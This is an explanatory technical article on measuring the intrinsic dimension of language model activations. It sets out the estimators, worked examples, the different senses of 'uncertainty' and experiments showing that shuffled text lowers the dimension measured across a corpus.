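# Intrinsic dimension of language model activations and its link to uncertainty

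## What intrinsic dimension means for a language model's activations

The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a set of points is the number of independent directions along which the points vary. Large language models turn text into vectors with thousands of coordinates, but the ID of these vectors seems to be only in the tens. Several research groups have asked whether ID rises when a model is uncertain about its input. Their results conflict, partly because ID can be measured on several sets of vectors and "uncertain" can describe at least five situations.

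### Hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. A series of layers then updates these vectors. At each layer, a token's vector can take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

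A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer, and its number of coordinates is the ambient dimension. "Activations" is a looser name for the same numbers. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B, four openly downloadable models that often appear in this research, each have 32 layers and an ambient dimension of 4,096. In each of them, a 1,000-token document produces 32,000 hidden states, each a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

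### A bent sheet in a room

If specks of dust are scattered across a curved sheet of paper hanging in a room, locating one takes three numbers measured from the walls and floor, but only two measured along the paper. The ambient dimension is three, the ID is two, and bending the paper further changes neither. Principal component analysis, one of the simplest tools, fits straight axes to data, so it needs three axes for a bent sheet and overstates its dimension. Most work on language models instead uses distances between neighbouring points, because a small enough patch of a curved sheet is nearly flat.

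Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, describe ID as the number of independent features needed to describe the data locally with minimal loss of information. In five models with an ambient dimension of 4,096, they found IDs on the order of ten. (The term has a second use: Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, mean by it the smallest number of trainable parameters with which a model reaches a set accuracy on a task, which is a different quantity.)

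A model's activations for some concepts lie on curved, low-dimensional shapes. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", with 188 stars, constellations and other objects in place of X. They fitted a linear map from the hidden states to positions in the night sky, leaving out one object at a time. In all but one model, the map placed the missing object reasonably well, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees, not much more than the radius of a typical constellation. The objects' hidden states were arranged on a sphere, whose surface has two dimensions but spans three linear directions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found something similar in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where character counts lie along low-dimensional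 curves that the model uses to place line breaks. Each of these findings concerns a single concept. The ID of a mixed collection of texts is much less specific, because it reflects all the ways in which the texts differ.

Describing activations as sheets or curves assumes the manifold hypothesis, which says that data with many coordinates lie on or near a smooth surface (a manifold) of far fewer dimensions. Anyone can draw a smooth curve through a finite set of points, so drawing one is not evidence that the parts of the curve between the points mean anything.

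The hidden states for the days of the week form a ring in calendar order, but the ring looks more like seven separate states than a continuous circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved a hidden state around this ring in equal steps, early in the network. The model's output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. Adding a clock time to the sentence shifted the hidden state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days sit 44 to 60 degrees apart. Weekdays in ordinary web text did not fill the gaps either. More broadly, the statistical tests in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reject that hypothesis for some of the vectors that models first use to represent tokens.

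### Which set of points

Intrinsic dimension (ID) is a property of a set of hidden states, called a point cloud, not of a single vector. One point in a room could lie on a curve, on a surface or in a solid region, and its three coordinates don't show which. Researchers build the point cloud in three main ways.

Corpus-level ID is computed from many texts, using the hidden state of each text's last token as one point. Cheng and colleagues used batches of 10,000 sequences, each 20 tokens long. They chose the last token because only its hidden state can contain information about the whole text. The result is one number per layer for the entire collection, so it can't identify any one text as unusual.

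Prompt-level ID uses all the tokens of one text. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) cut 2,244 documents to their first 1,024 tokens and estimated a separate ID for each document at each layer. The estimate becomes reliable only when the prompt has around 500 tokens or more. They put typical values at around 10 for a single prompt and around 40 for a corpus, and stress that the two point clouds have different geometry.

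Local ID is assigned to a single point but estimated from that point and its neighbours, because one point alone isn't enough to estimate a dimension. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) represents each excerpt by its last token, finds that token's 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 reference excerpts, and estimates the dimension of the neighbourhood. The estimate describes the excerpt's surroundings at least as much as the excerpt itself, and it could change with a different reference set. *Less is More* (2025) pools tokens from across a corpus, not just last tokens, and finds each sampled token's neighbours within the pool.

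So "this prompt has a high ID" may mean either that the prompt's own tokens spread out in many directions relative to one another, or that its last token sits in a region where the last tokens of *other* texts spread out in many directions. I see no reason to expect the two to be correlated.

 

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, gives another count. Unlike ID, the number of active features is defined for a single vector. The two counts can also differ. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found families of features that tile the low-dimensional curves tracking character counts.

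### Five things called uncertainty

Two of the five senses come straight from the model's output probabilities. Predictive entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability before the next token arrives. Surprisal measures how improbable the token that did arrive was. If $p(v \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of token $v$ after the tokens $x_{<i}$, then

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x_{<i}), \qquad s_i = -\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

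Perplexity turns the surprisals of a text of $N$ tokens into one figure, the exponential of their average:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\right).$$

Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.90, and "sofa" and "roof" 0.05 each. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.39 whatever comes next. The surprisal is 0.11 if the next word is "mat" and 3.00 if it is "roof". Entropy is the average surprisal to expect if the model's probabilities are right. Viswanathan and colleagues found that average entropy and average surprisal were nearly equal over their long documents, though the two can differ widely on individual tokens.

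Entropy also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability. If the model in the example spread the remaining 0.10 evenly over 10,000 words, the surprisal of "mat" would stay at 0.11, but the entropy would rise to about 1.25. For this reason, *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures, one based only on the probability of the chosen token and the other on the whole distribution.

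Whole answers add a further complication, because many wordings can express the same answer. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *U-Space* that the probability of a sequence depends on its length and exact words, so it is a poor measure of the answer's reliability. A model may also spread its probability over several correct responses, which *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) distinguishes from a lack of knowledge.

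The third sense of uncertainty is unfamiliarity. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the model's training data, and the related term *epistemic* uncertainty means uncertainty that more training could remove. Both differ from entropy. "The coin came up" is a familiar phrase but has at least two good continuations. A made-up word repeated fifty times may appear nowhere in the training data, yet the next repetition is easy to predict.

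Task difficulty is a separate property. A long multiplication is difficult even though it has one right answer and contains nothing unusual. Confusingly, Grünefeld and colleagues use "difficulty" to mean *aleatoric* uncertainty, the variability that no amount of training could remove. A long multiplication has no uncertainty of this kind, unlike a coin toss.

The last sense is a wrong answer, and models often give wrong answers with high confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) picked questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them again in a slightly different prompt, such as one written in the voice of a child with a school project. They kept the questions that the model now got wrong. Even with the certainty threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were classified as confident,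 and many right answers were classified as uncertain.

*HACK*, a 2025 follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, sorts wrong answers by whether the model is certain and whether it can produce the right answer when asked directly, and describes errors of all four kinds. Entropy can also be low when there is no answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions produces "I don't know" with the same low entropy as a confident fact.

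### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that uncertain inputs occupy higher-dimensional regions of a model's activation space. Three kinds of point cloud and five senses of uncertainty give fifteen versions of this hypothesis, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) linked local intrinsic dimension (ID) to wrong answers in an early paper, *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*. They reasoned that truthful answers are closer to natural human language, which is highly structured, so their hidden states should vary in few directions. They expected more directions for untruthful answers, which mix a human-written prompt with the model's own continuation. For entropy, the intuition is more mathematical. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final hidden states, so hidden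 states that can vary in more directions can favour more alternative tokens. Viswanathan and colleagues work through an idealised case in which the expected entropy grows roughly as the logarithm of the dimension.

These intuitions are plausible, but a simpler possibility is that uncertainty changes where a hidden state lies without changing how many directions its neighbours vary along. Braun and colleagues built four directions from words for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. Pushing hidden states along those directions made models respond hesitantly even to simple questions. Gupta and colleagues' weekday experiments are also consistent with this possibility. For sentences that hedged between two days, the hidden states varied mainly along the line belonging to a single day and did not fill in the arc between the two.

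The opposite hypothesis is also plausible. A model may need more directions for text whose grammar and meaning it can extract, because there is more to represent. Nonsense would then leave its hidden states in a region of lower dimension. On this view, high dimension is a sign of successful processing, which is roughly how Cheng and colleagues interpret the rise in corpus-level ID in the middle layers of the models they studied.

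## How intrinsic dimension is estimated

Testing either hypothesis requires estimating a dimension from a finite set of hidden states. Most of this research uses distance-based estimators, which rely on the fact that a ball's volume grows as its radius to the power of its dimension. Doubling the radius multiplies a disc's area by 4 and a solid ball's volume by 8. If the density of points is constant, the number of neighbours within a given distance grows at the same rate. Counting neighbours at increasing distances therefore gives the dimension, however many coordinates each point has.

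### The maximum likelihood estimator

In 2004, Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this fact into a formula, now usually known as the MLE. Take one point and call the distances to its $k$ nearest neighbours $T_1, \dots, T_k$, from nearest to farthest. The farthest neighbour sets the radius of a ball. If the cloud is flat and evenly dense inside that ball, each of the $k-1$ nearer neighbours is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The probability that one of them lies within distance $t$ is then the ratio of two volumes:

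$$P(T \le t) = \left(\frac{t}{T_k}\right)^d.$$

The density has cancelled out, which is why the formula works in both sparse and crowded regions. Next, replace each distance by $u = \log(T_k/T)$, which is 0 at the edge of the ball and grows towards its centre. The probability that $u$ exceeds a value $s$ is $e^{-ds}$. This is an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$, so the average of the observed logarithms estimates $1/d$, and the inverse of that average estimates $d$:

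$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

This value of $d$ also makes the observed distances most probable, which is why it is called the "maximum likelihood" estimate. Levina and Bickel derived it slightly differently, by treating the neighbours as a Poisson process, in which points fall independently at a constant rate per unit of volume.

They also showed that dividing by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ removes a small upward bias, and that the corrected estimate has a standard deviation of about $d/\sqrt{k-3}$. If the true dimension is 10, the standard deviation is about 2.4 with 20 neighbours and 0.3 with 1,000.

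Levina and Bickel estimated the ID of a whole cloud by averaging the estimates for its points. MacKay and Ghahramani later pointed out that maximum likelihood gives the harmonic mean instead, which averages the inverses and then inverts the result. The choice matters most when $k$ is small. In *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) found that the ordinary mean is very inaccurate for small $k$ and that the harmonic mean is much more accurate.

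### A worked example

Suppose a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. The logarithms of 2.0/1.0, 2.0/1.2 and 2.0/1.5 are 0.693, 0.511 and 0.288. Their average is 0.497, and the estimated dimension is the reciprocal of that, about 2.0. Multiplying every distance by ten would not change the estimate, because it depends only on the ratios.

Now add 9 to each distance instead. The neighbours are at 10, 10.2, 10.5 and 11, the average logarithm falls to 0.072, and the estimate rises to about 13.8. (Four neighbours are far too few in practice: by the formula above, the standard deviation would be as large as the dimension itself.)

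The estimate rises whenever neighbours become nearly equidistant from a point, and high dimension is one possible cause. Half of a disc's area lies beyond 71% of its radius, but in 100 dimensions half of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.7% of the radius, so almost all neighbours are close to the edge.

Isolation has the same effect. Suppose a point lies 10 units to the side of a straight line, and its neighbours are on the line at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 units from the spot closest to the point. The four distances run from 10.01 to 10.20, and the MLE gives a dimension of about 72, even though all five points lie in a plane. Binnie and colleagues note that distance-based estimators generally ignore the ambient space and can return a value higher than its dimension. In research on uncertainty, an unfamiliar input could therefore get a high local ID simply because it is far from everything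 in the reference set.

Noise can also raise the estimate. Independent noise in many directions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. If it added 4 to each squared distance in the original example, the estimate would rise from 2.0 to 5.4.

### TwoNN and GRIDE

The MLE assumes constant density all the way out to the $k$-th neighbour. Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, reduced this demand as far as possible with TwoNN, which uses only a point's first two neighbours. For each point, TwoNN takes the ratio $\mu$ of the second distance to the first. By the same volume argument, the share of points with a ratio of at most $\mu$ is

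$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log\bigl(1-F(\mu)\bigr) = d\,\log\mu.$$

Plotting the left side of the second equation against $\log\mu$ for all points should give a straight line through the origin, with slope $d$. A few very large ratios can tilt the line, so Facco and colleagues leave out the largest 10%. On a 20-dimensional test set with many outliers, this changed the estimate from 6 to 22.

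TwoNN estimates intrinsic dimension (ID) from the ratio of each point's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours. A single ratio contains little information about the ID, so TwoNN combines the ratios from all points into one estimate for the whole cloud. This estimate also depends on small differences in distance. For data of ID $d$, the median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and only 1.017 in forty.

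Noise also distorts the distances to the two nearest neighbours the most. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, warn that noise can grossly inflate the ID at short distances. One remedy is to discard points at random until the remaining neighbours are farther apart, but the smaller sample makes the estimate less precise. Their estimator, GRIDE, keeps all the points and compares the distances to farther neighbours, usually the $n$-th and the $2n$-th. The ball that reaches the $2n$-th neighbour holds about twice as many points as the ball that reaches the $n$-th, so it has about twice the volume, and the ratio of their radii should be around $2^{1/d}$, where $d$ is the ID. A typical ratio of 1.07 therefore suggests an ID of about 10 at any $n$.

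For an exact estimate, GRIDE finds the $d$ that maximises the likelihood of all the observed ratios, each of which has the density

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{n-1}}{B(n,n)\,\mu^{(2n-1)d+1}},$$

where $B(n,n)$ is a constant that does not depend on $d$. With $n=1$, this is the TwoNN distribution.

Viswanathan and colleagues tried GRIDE on one 1,024-token prompt at scales up to the 128th and 256th neighbours, and used the second and fourth for their main results. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, averaged the estimates from six scales, up to the 32nd and 64th neighbours. They also show that the MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE are all meant to estimate the same quantity, the rate at which the probability inside a ball shrinks as its radius does. However, they argue that in real networks the estimates do not measure it accurately.

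### Angles and trees

Expected simplex skewness (ESS) uses angles as well as distances. In its simplest version, it finds the centre of a point's neighbours and draws lines from it to pairs of neighbours. If the neighbours lie along one line, the angle between any two of these lines is 0 or 180 degrees, and its sine is 0. In a high-dimensional ball, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the sine is close to 1. The expected value of the sine is 0.64 in two dimensions, 0.79 in three and 0.95 in ten. ESS averages the sines, giving more weight to neighbours far from the centre, and finds the dimension whose expected value matches this average.

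Domenichelli and colleagues leave the point itself out of this calculation, so in the example of the isolated point beside a line, their version of ESS would give a dimension of 1, where the MLE gives 72. On real hidden states from the same excerpts, the MLE gave lower values than ESS and a flatter profile across the layers, but the linguistic features that best predicted ID were broadly similar for both. The size of an ID estimate thus depends heavily on the estimator, though patterns across inputs may hold for different estimators.

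In the tests by Binnie and colleagues, ESS did well on four of five criteria: it needed little tuning, worked with few points and in high dimensions, and varied little between samples. No estimator did consistently well on the fifth criterion, accuracy on curved or unevenly dense shapes.

Persistent-homology dimension is calculated from a whole cloud of points. In its usual form, the method connects all the points with the shortest possible network and measures how the total length grows as points are added. In $d$ dimensions, this length grows as the number of points to the power $1-1/d$, so doubling the points makes the network 1.41 times as long in two dimensions and 1.87 times as long in ten. The method becomes fragile at high dimensions because a small error in the exponent changes the estimate a lot. An exponent of 0.975 means 40 dimensions, while 0.980 means 50. Domenichelli and colleagues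 cite earlier work that applied the method to the tokens of single texts to distinguish human writing from machine writing.

### Linear measures

A second family of measures is linear. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions, called components, in which the points vary most. The variance along each component is an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of the points' covariance matrix. The simplest measure counts the components needed to reach a set share of the total variance. If the eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1, a threshold of 75% gives one component, 85% gives two and 95% gives three.

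Applying the analysis to small neighbourhoods still requires an arbitrary choice of which eigenvalues count. Binnie and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice, using neighbourhoods of 80 points. On a flat 20-dimensional cloud, the estimates ranged from 1 to 20.

Other linear measures avoid a threshold by asking how evenly the variance is spread. The participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

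This measure equals 1 if all the variance is along one axis, and $m$ if $m$ axes share it equally. Von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics, is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is each eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Its exponential is an effective number of directions.

Effective rank is also the exponential of an entropy, but it uses singular values. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, define it as

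$$\exp\left(-\sum_i q_i\log q_i\right), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j},$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix that has the hidden states as its columns. If the cloud's mean is zero, each singular value is proportional to the square root of an eigenvalue. Square roots narrow the gap between large and small values, so effective rank tends to be higher than the other two measures:

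| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Exponential of von Neumann entropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Two further details affect how to read an effective rank. Wang and colleagues do not subtract the mean, so whatever the hidden states have in common counts as a direction of its own. And a set of vectors cannot have an effective rank above its size. They sample ten answers to each question and use one hidden state from each, so their values cannot exceed 10. (How concentrated a single hidden state's own coordinates are is a separate matter, which none of these formulas measures.)

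### How linear and nonlinear dimension differ

A circle is a curved line, so its ID is 1. Points spaced evenly around it vary equally along two axes, so the participation ratio and the effective rank are both 2. The same points can be given 100 coordinates: the cosine and sine of the angle, of twice the angle, and so on up to fifty times the angle. The angle still determines each point, so the ID is still 1. But the points now vary equally along 100 perpendicular axes, so both linear measures are 100.

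A neighbour-based estimator needs enough points for the nearest ones to lie on the same short stretch of the curve before it can find that the curve has one dimension. With only a few dozen points, the nearest neighbours would lie on different bends at nearly equal distances, so the estimate would also be too high.

Linear measures can also give lower estimates than neighbour-based ones. Levina and Bickel generated five-dimensional clouds and stretched them along one axis by making the coordinates more and more correlated. The MLE did not drop until the correlation was very close to 1, whereas a correlation of 0.5 lowers the participation ratio to 2.5. Linear measures depend on how much variance each direction has, which has little effect on neighbour-based estimators as long as the cloud is thicker in every direction than the distance between neighbours.

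A rise in effective rank is a different finding from a rise in ID, because effective rank can rise while ID stays the same. This could happen if the hidden states spread more evenly over the same directions, or if the surface they lie on bends through more directions.

### Where the assumptions fail

Hidden states are unlikely to have constant density, because text corpora contain repeated phrases and near-identical passages. In the worked example, moving the nearest neighbour from a distance of 1.0 to 0.01 would lower the estimate from 2.0 to about 0.5. An exact duplicate would be at distance zero, where the formula is undefined.

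Viswanathan and colleagues found that the density around tokens within prompts is roughly constant out to about 20 neighbours, well beyond the four they use. Yin and colleagues use 500 neighbours, where constant density is much less plausible. As a correction, they compute the MLE at a range of neighbourhood sizes, fit a curve to the results, and extrapolate to a neighbourhood of zero radius.

The neighbourhood must also be nearly flat, which *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) calls the flatness assumption. When this assumption fails, the estimate can be too high or too low, and it is hard to predict which. Binnie and colleagues sampled 2,500 points from each of two curved six-dimensional shapes, a sphere and the set of rotations of four-dimensional space. As $k$ grew, the MLE settled below 6 on the sphere and above 6 on the rotations.

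Another assumption is that the points are independent samples. Even when they are, nearby points share neighbours, so their local estimates are correlated. This mattered little in Levina and Bickel's simulations, where a formula that ignored the correlations predicted the spread of the estimates to within roughly 30–40%. Those simulations used independent draws from a known distribution, but the hidden states in a prompt are not independent, because each can depend on all the earlier tokens. A prompt of 1,024 tokens may therefore contain much less information than 1,024 independent points.

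### Noise, sample size and scale

More data can raise an ID estimate. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 directions. With samples of about 1,000 points, TwoNN gave a dimension of 2. In larger samples, the nearest neighbours were closer together, and the estimate rose once the noise made up a noticeable part of the distances between them. Both estimates are valid, because the cloud is two-dimensional except at short distances, where the noise adds many more dimensions.

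Choosing the number of neighbours, $k$, doesn't fix the distance scale at which the intrinsic dimension (ID) is estimated. The tenth-nearest neighbour is much closer in a cloud of 50,000 points than in one of 1,000, and repetitive vocabulary can also bring neighbours closer. Two clouds of the same shape may therefore yield different ID estimates at the same $k$ because one is denser.

Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate with samples of different sizes and looking for a plateau, where the estimate stays constant. With GRIDE, one can vary $n$ instead of the sample size. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose the neighbourhood size adaptively.

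If $k$, the number of neighbours, is small, the estimate is unstable and sensitive to noise, but a larger neighbourhood is more likely to be curved or unevenly dense. Domenichelli and colleagues chose 1,000 neighbours mainly for stability, and they caution that a stable estimate is not necessarily local. Each of their neighbourhoods contains a fifteenth of the reference set. A larger sample makes this trade-off easier, but the number of points needed rises steeply with the dimension, and most estimators underestimate the dimension by a larger margin as it increases.

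### What a study needs to report

An ID of 12 means little without the point cloud, the layer, the estimator, the scale, the number of points and the length of the texts. Three of the studies already introduced differ on nearly all of these:

| Study | Point cloud | Layers | Estimator and scale | Points | Text length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | All | GRIDE, neighbours 2 and 4 | 1,024 | 1,024 tokens |
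| Domenichelli and colleagues | Last tokens of many excerpts | One early, one middle, one late | ESS, 1,000 neighbours | 15,000 | Up to 100 tokens |
| Yin and colleagues | Last tokens of many model answers | The one after the layer with the highest ID | MLE, 500 neighbours | 2,000 | Varies |

Text length is an easily overlooked influence on ID estimates. In a prompt-level study, the number of points equals the length of the prompt, so a longer prompt has a denser cloud and may get a different ID for that reason alone. Viswanathan and colleagues cut every prompt to the same length to rule this out. In a study of last tokens, each text contributes one point whatever its length, but the point from a longer text can reflect more text. If the uncertain texts are also longer, either property could explain a difference in ID.

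## Shuffled text lowers the dimension measured across a corpus

Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling a corpus lowered its intrinsic dimension (ID) in the middle layers of all five language models they tested. Under the hypothesis that uncertain inputs have higher ID, shuffling should raise it, because a model has little chance of predicting the next word in shuffled text and its training data contains little like it.

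### The rise and fall across layers

The five models were OPT 6.7B, Llama 3 8B, Pythia 6.9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, each with 32 layers. The text came from Bookcorpus (novels), WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and the Pile (a mixture of web pages, books, code and other sources). Cheng and colleagues drew five batches of 10,000 passages from each corpus. Each passage was 20 tokens long and could end anywhere in a sentence. They used GRIDE to estimate each batch's ID at every layer. For each model and corpus, they looked for a scale at which the estimate was stable, typically around the 32nd and 64th neighbours. Halving or doubling the scale barely changed the results.

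In four of the models, ID began to rise around layer 6 or 7, peaked, and was mostly back down by layer 20. OPT's peak came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second rise near the end, which was smaller than the first except in OLMo. Passages of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models Cheng and colleagues checked. A smaller and a larger Pythia model had the same profile, with a higher peak in the larger one.

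Several groups have since found similar profiles in other models. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied TwoNN to the last tokens of 100-word WikiText passages, again in batches of 10,000. Three of its six models, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 14B and OLMo 2 13B, were not covered in the earlier work. The dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six models, and in three it peaked again near the end.

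*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) measures ID in six smaller models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The ID peaked between 19 and 22 with TwoNN and between 23 and 30 with the MLE. The MLE estimate fell to between 11 and 17 by the final layer. The peak hardly depended on the ambient dimension, which ranged from 768 to 2,048. Mabrok pooled every token of the passages, about 1,800 hidden states per layer, instead of using one point per text, so these are not strictly corpus-level IDs.

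Two other papers extend the pattern to Qwen3 models. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) reports phases of high ID in Qwen3 and in KaLM Embedding, a model that turns texts into single vectors. The hidden states for image captions best predicted human brain activity just after the last of these phases. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) applies a linear measure to the outputs of each layer's feed-forward block, which processes tokens one at a time and adds its outputs to the hidden states. In all six models tested, including Qwen3 8B, these outputs had their highest dimension in the middle layers. Schulte and Rügamer dispute that such profiles measure dimension accurately, but the rise and fall of the estimates is well replicated.

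### Shuffling a whole corpus

Cheng and colleagues shuffled all the tokens of a corpus and cut the result into 20-token passages. This kept each word as common as before but removed grammar and topic. The ID estimates for this text stayed low throughout the network, and the middle-layer peak was much smaller than for ordinary text. This is evidence against the hypothesis when ID is measured across a corpus and the text is unfamiliar because it is meaningless.

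Cheng and colleagues chose the neighbourhood scale separately for normal and shuffled text, which makes the comparison less exact. But the scale is unlikely to explain the lower dimension of shuffled text, because it was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the scale for normal text. For Llama, it was four times as large on Bookcorpus and a quarter as large on WikiText.

A comparison of the unshuffled corpora supports the same conclusion. Bookcorpus had the lowest ID of the three in every model, though its peak was still well above those of the shuffled corpora. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because Bookcorpus, which consists entirely of lower-case novels, is the least similar to the models' training data. Novels may also differ less from one another than web pages, books and code do.

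The peak also depends on training. Using copies of Pythia saved at many points during training, Cheng and colleagues found that ID rose at every layer as training went on, and the peak became more pronounced. They describe the peak as absent in untrained models, but their evidence comes from Pythia alone, and the earliest copy they list is from step 512 of 143,000, when the model had already had a little training.

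### What the peak may represent

Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as a phase of linguistic abstraction, in which the model first forms a full representation of a text's grammar and meaning. To test this, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to extract particular facts from the hidden states at each layer. As ID rose, probes for a sentence's length and the words it contained became less accurate. Probes for detecting swapped adjacent words, swapped clauses, or a randomly replaced word reached their best accuracy, or came close to it, during the peak. So did classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments.

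OPT provides the most useful evidence because its dimension peaks about ten layers later than that of the other models. Its probes for grammar and meaning also reached their best accuracy later, which suggests that the two changes are linked and don't both fall near the middle of a network by coincidence. This is still a correlation, because Cheng and colleagues did not constrain a layer's dimension to test whether the model became worse at grammar. They propose this as future work.

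They also compared the peak with how well each model predicted each corpus, measured by average surprisal. Across the 15 pairs of a model and a corpus, surprisal tended to be lower where the peak was higher (rank correlation −0.46, p = 0.09) and where it came earlier (0.65, p = 0.01). These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the 15 pairs involve only five models and three corpora.

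### Fewer distinctions between texts

If high ID comes from successful processing, shuffled text may have low ID because the model can extract fewer distinctions from it. Sentences like "The nurse thanked the driver" differ in who acted, what they did and whom they did it to. If the model represents each of these separately, each can add directions along which the hidden states vary. In "driver the thanked nurse the", the model can still detect which words are present but not who thanked whom, so the hidden states for many such texts would vary in fewer ways.

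Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, tested this idea on artificial sentences in which they controlled the number of independent choices. Their main template has 17 words, including about a dozen slots for words such as jobs, nationalities, animals and colours, with a list of 50 words for each slot. In the freest version, they filled every slot independently. In the most restricted version, they tied neighbouring slots in groups of four, so that one choice determined all the words in a group. This reduced the number of independent choices from 12 to 3 without changing how often each word appeared. They then made a shuffled copy of each version by reordering the words within each sentence.

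Lee and colleagues used TwoNN to estimate the ID of last-token hidden states, taking 10,000 sentences at a time, in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and seven sizes of Pythia. Shuffling the words lowered the ID in every model. In the Pythia models they tracked through training, once training was complete, the freest version of the dataset had an ID about 25 higher than the most restricted version when the words were in order. After shuffling, the difference was small, even though the freest version still contained far more combinations of words.

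Early in training, the ID of shuffled text did reflect this variety. That changed around step 1,000, shortly before the models' scores on language and reasoning tests began to rise quickly. Shuffling also made almost no difference to the ID of five-word sentences, but it made more difference for longer ones. Both findings fit the explanation, since a model must learn grammar before its absence can affect the ID, and shuffling a short sentence removes little grammar.

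Part of the fall may simply reflect a greater variety of final words. The original sentences all end in one of 50 job names, but a shuffled sentence can end in any of several hundred words. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found that the number of different final words strongly affects ID. They built sets of 10,000 WikiText passages ending in anywhere from 1 to 10,000 different nouns. Adding nouns lowered the ID as long as each noun ended enough passages to supply all of a point's nearest neighbours, but raised it once neighbourhoods had to include passages ending in other nouns.

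TwoNN uses only each point's two nearest neighbours, so the experiment by Lee and colleagues probably falls under the first case. Shuffling could then lower the ID just by increasing the variety of final words. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues does not have this problem, because their passages could end anywhere and the mix of final words was about the same before and after shuffling.

### Linear dimension can move the other way

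Lee and colleagues also counted the principal components needed to account for 99% of the variance. Shuffling raised this count but lowered the TwoNN estimate, which can happen when a surface bends through more directions. The component count also grew much more with model size. Across the Pythia models, it rose by about 46 for every 100 extra coordinates when the freest sentences were in their normal order, and by 62 when the same sentences were shuffled. The TwoNN estimate rose by less than 0.3 in both cases.

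Lee and colleagues conclude that linear dimension reflects the variety of word sequences, whereas ID reflects variety of meaning. They measured the variety of word sequences by the size of each dataset after compression with gzip, since repetitive text compresses well. The rank correlation between this size and linear dimension was at least 0.86 in seven of the nine models. The correlation with ID was not above 0.05 in any model.

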